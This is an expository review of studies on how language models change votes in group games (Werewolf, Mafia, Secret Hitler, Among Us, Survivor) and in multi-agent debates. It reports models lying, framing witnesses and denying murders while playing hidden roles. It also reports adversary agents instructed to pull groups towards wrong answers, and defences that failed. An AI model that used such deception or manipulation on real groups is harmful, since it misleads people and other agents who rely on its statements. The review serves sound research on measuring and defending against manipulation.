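# How well language models change votes in groups, and how to measure it

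## How experiments on group votes work

Language models now take part in group conversations with people and other models, and some of these conversations end in a vote. A multi-party setting is a conversation among three or more participants that usually ends in a vote or a joint decision. Since about 2023, researchers have built such settings, mostly from party games that involve bluffing and accusation, to test whether one model can change how the rest of the group votes.

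Werewolf is the best known of these games. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to work out who they are and vote them out. Suppose a model playing a werewolf accuses an innocent villager, repeats the accusation each time it speaks, and the group then votes that villager out. The accusation may have made no difference. The group may have had to vote somebody out, the villager may already have looked suspicious, and someone else may have made the argument that persuaded the group. The transcript gives the order of the speeches and votes, but to tell whether the accusation caused the result, we would also need to know how the same game would have gone without it.

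### Persuasion and manipulation

The persuader is the participant, model or human, who tries to change how others vote. A listener is a voter the persuader tries to sway. The pushed option is what the persuader wants listeners to vote for, such as a player to throw out, an answer to a question or a proposal. Vote manipulation means changing other participants' votes through talk, often deceptive talk, and does not include tampering with the count.

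Researchers do not all use the words "persuasion" and "manipulation" in the same way. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. This includes rational persuasion, which offers facts, reasons and evidence that the target can weigh and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses the target's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They treat deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a type of manipulation. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) nests the terms in the same way but notes that other authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, follows that narrower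 usage, in which persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation deceives them.

A werewolf who accuses a villager is manipulating on either usage, since the werewolf knows the charge is false. Some other moves are less clear. In *Putting the Con in Context*, Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) recorded people playing Mafia, the older name for Werewolf, and distinguished falsehoods, lies and deception. A falsehood is a statement that is not true, a lie is a statement the speaker does not believe, and deception is causing another person to hold a false belief. A player can therefore deceive with true statements. Some mafia members in these games accused players they knew to be innocent, or invented motives for them. Others only suggested that it was too early to decide, although they knew everybody's role.

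The distinction is even harder to draw in groups. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) lists peer pressure among the forms of manipulation that do not seem to bypass reason, and voting in a group is close to being under peer pressure. A voter who joins the majority may be giving in or treating the majority as evidence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), an earlier source for such definitions, also describes the distinction as hard to maintain in practice.

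Vote counts also do not show whether a model manipulated the voters, because a vote changed by a lie counts the same as one changed by a sound argument. An experiment that only counts votes measures persuasion in the wide sense, and researchers have to look for manipulation in the transcript. They cannot infer manipulation from changed votes, or the reverse. In conversations between a model and a single person, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model behaved manipulatively did not consistently predict whether the person changed their mind.

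### The rules of the games

Mafia and Werewolf are hidden-role games in which a secret minority tries to survive the votes of an uninformed majority. Members of the minority know each other's roles, so they also know who is innocent. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), eight models play as two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a doctor. At night the werewolves agree on a victim, the doctor chooses one player to protect, and the seer learns one player's true role. By day the survivors debate for up to eight turns and then vote, and a majority exiles a player. The villagers' side wins when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win when they are as numerous as their opponents.

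The seer can announce a discovery but cannot prove it, and a werewolf may claim to be the seer. Much of the game therefore depends on whom the other players believe. Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games in which players exchanged no information, and the villagers won 1.2% of them. When the simulated seer announced every werewolf it found and the villagers trusted it blindly, the villagers always won.

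The game's rules differ from study to study, and some of the differences directly affect voting. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), seven players may abstain, and an elected sheriff speaks last and casts 1.5 votes, so winning over the sheriff is worth more than winning over anyone else. A tie leads to more speeches and a second ballot. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), players vote one after another, so early voters can use their votes to persuade later ones.

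*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) uses Secret Hitler, another hidden-role game, in which players vote yes or no on a proposed government instead of naming a suspect. A liberal majority faces a few fascists who secretly coordinate around one player, "Hitler". Each round the players elect a government, which then enacts policies in secret, so a fascist who has helped to pass a damaging policy can plausibly deny it.

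Elimination games modeled on the television show *Survivor* have no secret teams. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private talk, makes a pitch to the whole group, and votes in secret to eliminate another player. Ties are broken at random. The last two players then make a final pitch, and the five eliminated players choose the winner, so a player may end up needing the vote of a rival it persuaded the group to remove.

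*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games, includes a six-player Survivor and a related game, Dead Last, which eliminates a player only on a strict majority, so players need a coalition to remove anyone. Every player in these games both persuades and listens, and the rules don't mark attempts at persuasion. The researchers therefore used a separate language model to read each speech and label any call for a joint vote against a named player. They then checked where the next votes went.

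In the last type of setting, a group settles on an answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) give three copies of the same model a question with fixed options or a numerical answer. Each copy first answers alone. In every later round, it receives the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' responses, then answers again. No copy has a secret role or an instruction to win the others over. Many of the questions have a right answer, so the researchers can check whether agreement moved the group towards it or away from it, which is impossible with a vote in Survivor.

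### What changes when there are more than two

In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a participant states a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, talks to one model for at least five exchanges, and states the belief again. Every new argument the participant hears in the chat comes from that model. No one else is there to contradict the model, and the participant can't watch how other listeners react.

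In a group, somebody usually contradicts a speaker's claim. Bailis and colleagues took an unofficial vote after every utterance in their debates, and the players did not remember these votes afterwards. The votes work as belief probes, which are private questions that record what a participant believes during the discussion, before it votes. In one debate the seer named a player called Derek as a werewolf, and the village split between those who believed the seer and those who now suspected the seer. Derek, who was a werewolf, invented a role and accused another player. The speech turned an undecided villager against Derek. The doctor still suspected the seer, and changed sides only when a third player, Tyler, backed the seer and pointed to Derek's odd behaviour.

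Listeners also see each other's positions, which can make a group agree without making it better informed. Batra and colleagues compared their debating models with copies that answered the same questions for the same number of rounds but never saw each other's responses. The debaters converged, and they agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often, depending on the model. Batra and colleagues estimate that three copies, after debating, were equivalent to roughly one independent opinion.

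One changed vote can therefore set off others. SocialGym describes this happening with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, in a game called Insider, where the group tries to identify a player who secretly knew the answer to a word puzzle. One player makes an accusation, and the others copy it word for word and vote accordingly. These groups were right about three times in four when they had found the word, so copying doesn't always lead a group to the wrong answer. But it makes credit hard to assign. If a persuader wins over one listener, whose speech then wins over two more, a count of the final ballots shows three changed votes but not who changed them.

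Open persuasion in a group can also attract scrutiny that private persuasion does not. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to score how assertive or accommodating models were, then had them play eight-player Werewolf. The more persuasive models did not win more often. The researchers suggest that leading the accusations makes a player more visible, which draws scrutiny in a game about hidden enemies.

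### Three reference points

An invented example shows how to judge a persuader's success when most votes go the way they argued. In a game with six players, where nobody may vote for themselves, the persuader argues for voting out a particular player. Over many repetitions of the game, 60% of the listeners' votes go to that player.

The chance baseline is the share of votes the pushed option would get if everyone voted at random among the permitted choices. With five players to choose from, it is 20%. The no-persuasion baseline is the share the pushed option gets in the same situation when nobody argues for it. In this example, the pushed player might still get 45% of the votes, perhaps because everyone noticed an earlier slip.

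| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | votes for the pushed player | 60% |
| Excess over chance | 60 − 20 | 40 points |
| Persuasion effect | 60 − 45 | 15 points |

The rows use the same ballots but differ in how much of the result they attribute to the persuader. Only the last row subtracts the votes that would have gone to the pushed player anyway. Even the 15 points are a net figure. The argument might have won 20 votes in every hundred and driven away 5, as Derek's speech drove away the undecided villager.

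The remaining reference point is the human baseline, the effect that human persuaders achieve in the same task. An effect of 15 points would be weak if people in the same seat achieved 30, but strong if they achieved 5. He, Huang and colleagues made a partial comparison of this kind by seating one person among seven models in 20 games of Werewolf, but they reported team wins and how long players survived, not how many votes the person changed.

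Published figures rarely come with all three reference points. In SocialGym's Survivor and Dead Last, after a player called for a joint vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to the named player, compared with 24% expected from random voting. That is 41 points above chance, almost the same as in the invented example. This difference does not measure how many votes the call caused, because a player may well call for a vote against someone the group already plans to remove.

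He and colleagues also replayed Survivor without the discussion. The share of ballots cast against the player who left fell from 78% to 62%. Random voting gives 55%, which is high because the player who leaves is by definition the one with the most votes. Discussion therefore concentrated the votes by 16 points, but this is the combined effect of everyone's talk, not of any one persuader.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such experiments about how well models sway group votes. In the text-based game *Hoodwinked* (2023), models playing killers often lied and shifted the blame onto others, which measurably affected the voting. But Bauer found that models playing fascists in Secret Hitler could not sustain their deception and hurt their own side's position. Those games were roughly 40% shorter than games among people.

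## The case that models already sway group votes

The evidence begins with models that are very weak by current standards. In 2023 Aidan O'Gara built *Hoodwinked*, a murder game for language models, and ran it with GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in rising order of ability. The experiment is still useful because O'Gara also ran the game without discussion, so we can compare how the players voted with and without it.

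### Eyewitnesses who changed their votes

The players search a locked house for a key while one of them, the killer, tries to murder the rest. Anyone in the room when a murder happens sees who did it. The survivors then each make one short statement and vote simultaneously, and whoever gets the most votes leaves the game. Eyewitnesses know who the killer is before anybody speaks, so they don't need the discussion to identify the killer, but the killer has a chance to change their minds during it.

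When GPT-3 Curie played the game, eyewitnesses to the murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time with it, a drop of 12 points. The silent games provide a baseline without persuasion, so the drop roughly measures the effect of the killers' persuasion, though innocent players also talked and may have accused the wrong person, and a model as weak as Curie may lose track of what it saw once more text follows. O'Gara attributes the drop to the killers, who often denied the murder and sometimes claimed that the witness was framing them.

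GPT-3.5 eyewitnesses voted correctly every time, with or without discussion, so the effect appeared only in the weaker of the two models O'Gara tested this way.

Discussion helped the groups overall. Curie groups banished the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% with it, and the rate for GPT-3.5 groups rose from 32% to 43%. Only about one murder in five had an eyewitness, and players who hadn't seen the murder could learn who did it only from the discussion. After a discussion, these players were 22 points more likely to vote for the killer. A killer could therefore change some eyewitnesses' votes and still be more likely to be banished than without a discussion, so the killers' survival rate is a poor measure of how many votes they changed.

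O'Gara also argues by comparing more and less advanced models in the role of killer. Each of the four models played the killer against groups made up of each model, which gives 24 comparisons between a more and a less advanced killer facing the same opponents. In 18 of the 24, the groups banished the more advanced killer less often. On average, they banished the less advanced killer in 51% of games and the more advanced one in 36%.

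O'Gara argues by elimination that persuasion explains this. The more advanced killers were hardly more careful about witnesses (20% of their murders had one, against 21% for the less advanced killers), and they killed about as many players per game. The gap appeared mostly in the votes of players who had not seen the murder and so depended on the discussion. These players voted against the more advanced killer less often in 19 of the 24 comparisons.

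The argument is reasonable, but the more advanced model's 18 wins in 24 comparisons are unevenly spread. In O'Gara's table of results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 won all 16 of their comparisons with the GPT-3 models. In the other eight, Curie against Ada and GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, the more advanced model won only twice. The data support a jump between GPT-3 and its successors, with no clear trend within either group. Some of that jump may also have little to do with persuasion. A killer that gives an incoherent alibi loses votes because of it, so a model that merely avoids incoherence would look more persuasive by comparison.

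### Why counting techniques is not enough

In *Among Them*, Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues (2025) tried to detect persuasion by labelling what players said in a game based on the video game *Among Us*. Four crewmates do chores around a map while one impostor tries to kill them. Each time somebody reports a body, the survivors discuss it and vote. Eight models played 640 games, with a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1).

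The researchers listed 25 persuasion techniques from psychology and rhetoric, and had Gemini Flash 1.5 read every discussion and tag the sentences that used one. It applied 23,571 tags and found all but three of the techniques (humour, sarcasm and self-deprecation) at least once. The players' instructions had not suggested any of the techniques. Impostors often used distraction, deception and projection (accusing others of what you have done yourself), but crewmates seldom did.

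This is good evidence that models try to persuade without anyone showing them how, but not that they succeed, because a sentence gets the same tag whether it persuaded every listener or none. The two most common techniques, appeals to logic and shifting the burden of proof, cover much of ordinary arguing, and honest crewmates appealed to logic much more than impostors did. The tags are also somewhat rough. On a sample of 11 games, the tagger's agreement with human annotators was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

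When Idziejczak and colleagues compared the tags with the results, players who used more persuasive phrases won less often (a correlation of −0.24). Accused players have more explaining to do, so they may use more of these phrases because they are already in trouble, and the phrases may have little to do with the loss. The correlation therefore doesn't show that persuasion backfires. Wins are also a loose measure of voting, because crewmates can win by finishing their chores or lasting until the round limit. GPT-4o's impostors spent 76% of their rounds pretending to do chores, and their games often reached the round limit without much need for a vote.

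The larger and smaller models also showed no statistically significant difference in wins. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, won the most games, with 100 out of 150, and GPT-4o won the fewest, with 60. This fits poorly with O'Gara's result, although O'Gara's models covered a far wider range of ability, from GPT-3 Ada to GPT-4.

In 31 of the 640 games, the impostor gave itself away, either by saying it was the impostor or by admitting that it had faked a chore. The crewmates remarked on this in only 8 of those 31 games. If listeners can miss a confession, then an impostor that survives the vote in any of these games may have survived more because the listeners were inattentive than because of anything it said.

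Testing whether a way of speaking changes votes requires changing the speech and holding everything else fixed. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* tests style this way in games of Werewolf. The researchers saved games partway through, reworded a player's messages to be simpler, more complex, blunter or more polite, checked that the content had stayed the same, and replayed the day. They compared each replay with a control replay of the same day. Over 30 games and 4,335 replays, the rewording did not change how much other players trusted the speaker, and no effect on votes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Before correction, the largest effect was that about 4 more votes in every hundred changed than in the control.

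These rewordings left the accusations and claims unchanged, so the experiment did not test whether lying works. But it does show that speeches can differ visibly in their rhetoric without changing the votes. I would therefore give the technique counts very little weight in this debate and look for studies that track votes.

### Calls to vote someone out

SocialGym reports that 65% of the other players' votes follow a call to vote someone out, against 24% by chance, across 240 games of Survivor and Dead Last with 4,769 speeches. Each game seats six different models, so the callers addressed a mixed audience, ranging from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-4o.

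GPT-5-mini was the most successful of the ten models tested. After its first call against a given player, 74% of the other players' votes went to that player, who left the game 69% of the time. GPT-5-mini also made the most calls. He et al. could compare 319 of its calls with its own next vote, but only 93 of GPT-4o's, although the two models gave a similar number of speeches. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so there is no reason to treat 74% as an upper limit.

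The labels seem sound enough for this purpose, although the model that labelled the calls read each speech without the full conversation around it. The researchers checked 40 of the labels that a simpler, rule-based method had missed, and confirmed 34. They also found that callers voted for the target they had named 83% of the time, and that three labelling methods gave nearly the same rates.

The serious objection is still that a caller may name someone the group already meant to remove. Suppose five of six players have each decided to vote against the sixth before anyone speaks. One of them calls for that vote, and the other four vote as they had planned. This measure counts all four as following the call, even though the caller changed no votes.

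He et al. report that strong models abandon their own target when it loses support and switch to one another player has named. A model that does this is good at noticing where the votes are heading, and a player who calls for a vote that was going to happen anyway will appear to have a large following. Part of GPT-5-mini's lead over the other models may therefore come from skill at reading the group. Counting only its first call against each player removes the repeats it made after the votes had gathered, but another player may still have named the same target first.

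Overlapping calls make the problem worse. If three players call for the same target and all three vote for that target, each appears to have won over the other two. The 65% accurately describes how often votes match calls, but adding up each caller's followers does not give the number of votes that calls changed.

The objection does not explain everything, though. In the replays without discussion, the votes scattered. They would have stayed just as concentrated if the groups had settled on their targets beforehand, so somebody's talk was moving votes. The objection also assumes that callers pick targets who are already in danger. When a caller targets a player who would otherwise have been safe, that player's no-persuasion baseline is below 24%, so the comparison with chance understates the call's effect. Callers who want to win presumably target safe players less often than endangered ones,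 so I expect the 41-point gap over chance to overstate the effect of the calls overall, but I can't tell from the data by how much.

The direct way to tell whether a call changed votes is to ask each listener privately how they intend to vote just before it and again just after. Bailis and colleagues did something similar in Werewolf with their unofficial votes after every utterance. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) uses a more systematic version, also for Werewolf. It marks every accusation in a set of games between models, then measures what the observing players believe about both the accuser and the accused immediately before and after it. Because only one message separates the two measurements, the cause of a change is much easier to identify. The same procedure in Survivor would distinguish calls that changed listeners' minds from calls that announced a plan they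 already had. Listeners still might not vote as they believe, since a player may vote with the majority to stay out of trouble.

### One adversary in a debate

The largest effects come from debates between models over questions that have a right answer. Researchers can assign one participant a wrong answer to argue for, and they know what each listener answered before hearing the argument. This removes the worst problem with the vote calls, which is that the persuader could choose to push an option that was already winning.

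In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates among three models. Two tried to answer correctly. The researchers gave the third, the adversary, a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it every round to stick to that answer. As in Batra and colleagues' debates, the models answered alone before they read each other's responses. The group's answer was the majority answer at the end. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of four sets, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, and ran them five times.

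In their main result, an adversary lowers the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%. Some of that drop requires no persuasion, because the adversary always casts one of the three votes for a wrong answer, so the group would do worse even if the other two ignored it. The change from the first round to the last is more informative about persuasion, since the adversary's vote is already wrong in the first round and any later change comes from the exchange of arguments.

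| Model in the debate | Change in group accuracy (points) | Change in agreement with the adversary (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −20 to −30 | +28 to +40 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12 to −25 | +33 to +43 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9 to −23 | +18 to +30 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −9 to −17 | +10 to +23 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −10 to −5 |

Each range covers the four sets of questions. The last column gives the share of listeners who had the same answer as the adversary at the end, minus the share who had it at the start. For GPT-3.5, that share rose by 40 percentage points on the questions about misconceptions. In a group of three, the adversary has a majority after persuading one listener.

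These shifts are large, and for four of the five models they appeared on every set of questions. The exception was GPT-4o. Its listeners moved away from the adversary's answer on all four sets, and the group's accuracy rose on two of them. Amayuelas and colleagues present the table as a measure of persuasive power, but each row lists only one model, and in their worked example the same model plays the adversary and both listeners. With that arrangement, we can't tell whether GPT-4o argued badly for wrong answers or was good at resisting them, or whether GPT-3.5 was persuasive or easily persuaded. To separate persuasiveness from resistance, the same adversary would have to face several kinds of listener, as O'Gara's killers did.

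The researchers also tried to strengthen the adversary by having it draft several arguments and submit the one that a second model ranked highest. On the misconception questions, this turned GPT-4o's small gain in accuracy into a loss of 5 points, but GPT-4o's listeners still agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start. The researchers interpret a fall in accuracy without a rise in agreement as a sign of some cause other than persuasion. With GPT-3.5, the same change lowered accuracy more than the original attack had, but raised agreement less.

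Amayuelas and colleagues extended some debates to nine rounds and found that listeners who had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Increasing the group to as many as six participants raised its overall accuracy, as expected when the adversary holds a smaller share of the votes, but accuracy still fell by a similar amount over the rounds. Warning the listeners that one participant might be trying to mislead them helped with some models but not others.

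In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues found that a single adversary lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Larger groups, longer debates and simple warnings did not reliably protect against it. Giving the adversary retrieved documents, even poor-quality ones, could make its flawed arguments more credible. The accuracy figures and the conclusions about defences are close to those of Amayuelas and colleagues, so I take this as support for the basic effect. It does not settle what happens when the listeners are a stronger model, which is where the earlier results did not hold.

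The adversary's intent may account for less of the damage than the word "attack" suggests, because models also mislead each other when they are all trying to be right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* describes debates between models of different ability, in which participants often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading their peers' reasoning. Accuracy could fall over the course of a debate even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. The adversarial studies would be easier to interpret if they had a control in which the third participant argued for the same wrong answer because of a sincere mistake. Comparing the two would show what the instruction to persuade adds. The sincere participant is just as good a test of whether a model's arguments can change other models' votes.

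Batra and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on that narrower question, again without an adversary. They compared debate with private reflection and also looked at when a model's answer changes. To do this, they interrupted a model right after it had read its peers' responses, before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer. In 65% of the cases where debate changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer, the forced answer was already the new one, compared with 22% of the cases where the model changed its answer after reconsidering alone. The other two models showed the same difference, though it was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B. When the forced answer after debate was already the new one, the model seems to have changed its vote on reading the other responses and written the justification afterwards.

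They also showed the listener only the peers' final answers, only their reasoning, or both, and measured how far each version moved it towards the other side. Overall, the reasoning had more influence than the answers alone, so the listeners were not just copying the others' choices. A stated track record also swayed them more than professional credentials did. All three listeners are small open models, but the researchers controlled exactly what each one read, which rules out the usual worry that the group was already heading towards that answer.

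## The case that models are poor at swaying groups

The adversaries that pulled other models towards wrong answers argued for only a few rounds and had to hide only their instructions. Hidden-role games are harder because a model playing a werewolf or a fascist has to keep up a false identity for the whole game, in front of listeners who can compare what it says with how it votes. On the sceptical view, models fail at this even though they know who their allies are, are allowed to lie, and often face listeners no stronger than they are. Bauer reaches this conclusion from Secret Hitler and suggests that models play fascists badly because training rewards them for being cooperative and honest.

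Results from Avalon, another hidden-role game, also suggest that models are poor at swaying groups. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), whose games included human players, reports that language-model agents had limited success on the Evil team. The researchers' own agent, which plays for the Good team, makes informed decisions but often fails to convey its reasoning persuasively, so models may be weak at honest argument as well as deception.

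### Fascists in Secret Hitler

Bauer's games have five players: three liberals, one fascist and Hitler, who knows who the fascist is. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and the players vote on the nomination. If it passes, the president draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and hands the other two to the chancellor, who enacts one of them. The deck starts with 11 fascist cards and 6 liberal ones, which makes it easier for a fascist to deny having had a liberal card to play. The liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three fascist policies are in force.

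Bauer tested five open models: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each model played at least 100 games against four simple bots.

The paper's impact score, the Game State Impact Rate, measures whether a model's turns in government helped its own side. A formula first rates the state of the game from −1 (a decisive fascist advantage) to +1 (a decisive liberal one):

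G = tanh(s × (tanh(r/5) + 1.2) / 2)

Here r is the number of the round, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The term s is a weighted sum of five things: the policies enacted, the cards left in the deck, the president's powers, how well the liberals guess the other players' roles, and the danger that they will elect Hitler. The impact score is the average change in G:

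impact = (1/N) × sum of (G after the action − G before it)

N is the number of rounds the model played in a given role. Bauer reverses the sign for the fascist and Hitler roles, so a positive score always means the model helped its side.

Suppose it is round 3, with one liberal and one fascist policy in force. For simplicity, let s consist only of the policy term, tanh(1.2 × (L/5 − F/6) × (1 + 2m)), where L and F are the numbers of liberal and fascist policies and m is the larger of L/5 and F/6. This gives s = 0.056 and G = 0.049. If a fascist's government now enacts a second fascist policy, s falls to −0.261 and G to −0.222. G has fallen by 0.271, so the fascist scores +0.271. If the government enacts a liberal policy instead, G rises to 0.383 and the fascist scores −0.335. A fascist who enacted one policy of each kind, each time from this same position, would average −0.032.

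| Player | Impact as fascist | Impact as Hitler | Games won as fascist | Games won as Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.030 | −0.058 | 24% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.003 | −0.029 | 44% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.019 | −0.052 | 33% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.019 | −0.016 | 48% | 86% |
| R1 Distill 70B | +0.010 | +0.023 | 59% | 97% |
| People, playing other people | | | 58% | 55% |

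Bauer's abstract calls the fascist models' scores consistently negative, but the results are more mixed. Four of the five models scored below zero when playing Hitler, and only two did when playing the ordinary fascist. All five scored above zero as liberals, so scores did differ between the roles.

The score also predicts wins poorly. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the worst scores as Hitler but won 85% of its games in that role. A Hitler who enacts liberal policies to look trustworthy loses points each time, even if that trust later helps him win the election that ends the game. Bauer attributes the high win rates to the fact that Hitler does best by acting like the most agreeable liberal at the table, which models have learned to do anyway. The ordinary fascist has to deceive more actively.

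The short games aren't clear evidence of failed deception either. Games with a model lasted 7.6 to 8.4 rounds on average, against 12.9 for games among people, but many were short because the fascist side won early. Hitler's election, a fascist win, ended 56% to 68% of the models' games and about 50% of the human games. Liberals also killed Hitler less often in the models' games. The human games came from experienced players, mostly in groups of seven, so the difference in length is partly due to differences in players and group sizes.

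### Voters who don't listen

The more serious problem is that a fascist in these games can't change a bot's vote by talking. Each of Bauer's bots keeps a reputation score for every other player, updates it from that player's actions, such as the policies they enact, and uses it to weight its choices. A language model writes the bots' chat messages, but what other players say to them doesn't affect these reputation scores. Talk might still affect the two parts of s that depend on guesses about roles, but the impact score mostly reflects how a model votes and plays its cards, so we can't use it to judge whether the model is persuasive.

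Bauer's measure of deception comes closer. After each round, Llama 3.3 70B read the fascist's messages and actions and guessed its role. A wrong guess or an "unknown" counted as successful deception, with half credit if the guesser confused the fascist with Hitler. The two reasoning models did worse than the others, partly because their private reasoning sometimes leaked into the public chat. Some of these leaks happened because the model reached the output limit before it finished thinking. Success also fell as the game went on, but some decline is inevitable as evidence builds up. Without the same measure for humans playing the fascist, we can't tell whether the models' success fell unusually fast.

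The comparison with rule-based play tests how models vote, not how well they persuade. Bauer took games between human experts, replayed each from one round before its end, and checked whether a model voted as the expert had. A bot following a popular strategy guide agreed with the expert up to 87% of the time, compared with about 60% for Llama 3.3 70B and 54% for random voting. The models approved between 55% and 95% of proposed governments, while people approved 53%. These results suggest that models are poor at judging what other players say, which would make a group of models easier to sway.

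### Mafia members who don't claim to be citizens

In Mafia, the voters can react to what players say. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) analyses 7,416 games among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, in groups of 8 to 100. After each game, the players rewrite private strategy notes and carry them into the next one. In the main version, everyone writes a short public statement at the same time and then votes.

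Mafia members claimed to be citizens in 60 of their 27,972 statements, or 0.2%, compared with 2.8% for real citizens. Groups voted out the mafia members who made this claim about 1.8 times as often as expected for that day, although the plausible range runs from almost no difference to 2.7 times. In 120 games with a detective, the counterpart of Werewolf's seer, no mafia member pretended to be the detective.

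These counts are strong evidence that the mafia rarely told one particular lie. They don't include accusations against players the mafia knew to be innocent, which Ibraheem and colleagues also define as lies. They also don't include evasion. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a finding by Milkowski and Weninger that models playing a version of *Among Us* deceived mostly by equivocating, and seldom by lying outright. The higher removal rate is also hard to interpret because players may make the claim when they are already at risk of removal, as they may with the persuasive phrases in *Among Them*.

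The players' first games show more clearly how the mafia failed. Before anyone had notes, 91% of citizens' opening statements announced that the speaker was a citizen, but only 30% of the mafia's did, so a missing announcement was a clue. Mafia members could have avoided giving this clue simply by making the same announcement. The first day's vote removed a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, compared with about 4 expected from blind voting. Huang and Xiao attribute roughly 40% of the effect to the missing announcements and the rest to other cues.

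The clue soon disappeared, but not because of the mafia's arguments. The share of citizens announcing their role fell to 21% within two generations of notes and later settled at 13%, and the mafia almost stopped claiming to be citizens. First-day votes went from three times as accurate as blind voting to 1.2 times. A count of eliminations would show the mafia surviving the first vote much more often, although the main change was in what the citizens said about themselves.

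Huang and Xiao also ran games in which players spoke one after another, and there the mafia lied more readily. In the first games, 2% of mafia members claimed to be citizens when they had heard no one else do so, compared with 39% after three such claims. So Claude Haiku 4.5 will sometimes tell this lie when it has an example to copy. When everyone writes at once, a mafia member has to anticipate what the citizens will say, and the model seems bad at that.

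First-day votes removed a mafia member in only one of these 23 turn-taking games. Players tended to vote for whoever spoke first, who was usually a citizen, so the copied lies may not explain the result. Chance could also have produced it.

### Werewolves who vote for the Jester

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a third side to the game, a Jester. The Jester wins only if the group votes it out, and then the villagers and the werewolves both lose. Each game has six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and a Jester, all played by the same model. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B each played 20 games. The werewolves won 5 of the 60 games, the villagers 22 and the Jester 33.

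A werewolf should never help to vote out the Jester, because doing so loses the game. But werewolves played by GPT-4.1 voted to eliminate the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, compared with 30–40% for Llama and 20–30% for DeepSeek. The models had been told that a suspicious-looking player might be the Jester. Mittal concludes that they vote for whoever looks most suspicious without working out who benefits.

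The werewolves may have had little evidence of who the Jester was. Mittal gave the finished transcripts to another model, which identified the Jester correctly 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four roles. Still, werewolves know who their partner is, so they could tell that any other suspicious player was either the Jester or an innocent villager. They had been warned about the risk of voting for the Jester, and they took that risk when they voted for such a player.

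More importantly, the persuader in this result is the Jester, and the werewolves are its listeners. The Jester tries to get itself voted out and succeeds in more than half of the games. DeepSeek's success rate as the Jester rose from 30% to 70% when it could read notes from its earlier games, although each figure comes from just ten games. This is a modest kind of influence, because looking guilty is easier than making another player look guilty. But the same models played both roles, so a general inability to affect votes would have held back the Jesters too.

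A control experiment that has received less emphasis is better evidence for the sceptics. Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and ran 11 games with GPT-4.1, and the werewolves won none of them. In the main games, werewolves labelled about 95–100% of their own statements as deceptive, and the other players rated werewolves and Jesters as far more suspicious than villagers. The model was plainly trying to mislead the group, and the group usually caught it. But GPT-4.1 played both the liars and the voters, so we can't tell whether it lies badly or detects lies well, which was also a problem in GPT-4o's debates. *WOLF*, the benchmark whose game engine Mittal adapted, argues instead that models in general deceive convincingly and are weak at detecting deception.

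### What could explain a weak result

A persuader might do poorly because the model is weak, the prompt is unhelpful, the model tends not to lie, or the listeners are hard to fool. Each of the three designs can rule out a different set of these explanations.

| Study | Weak model | Prompt | Reluctance to lie | Resistant listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | Not excluded | Not excluded: changing it reverses some scores | Excludes only a lack of permission | Not excluded: the bots ignore talk |
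| Huang and Xiao | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excludes a blanket refusal | Not excluded |
| Mittal | Excludes a quirk of one model | Excludes a missing warning about the Jester | Largely excluded | Not excluded |

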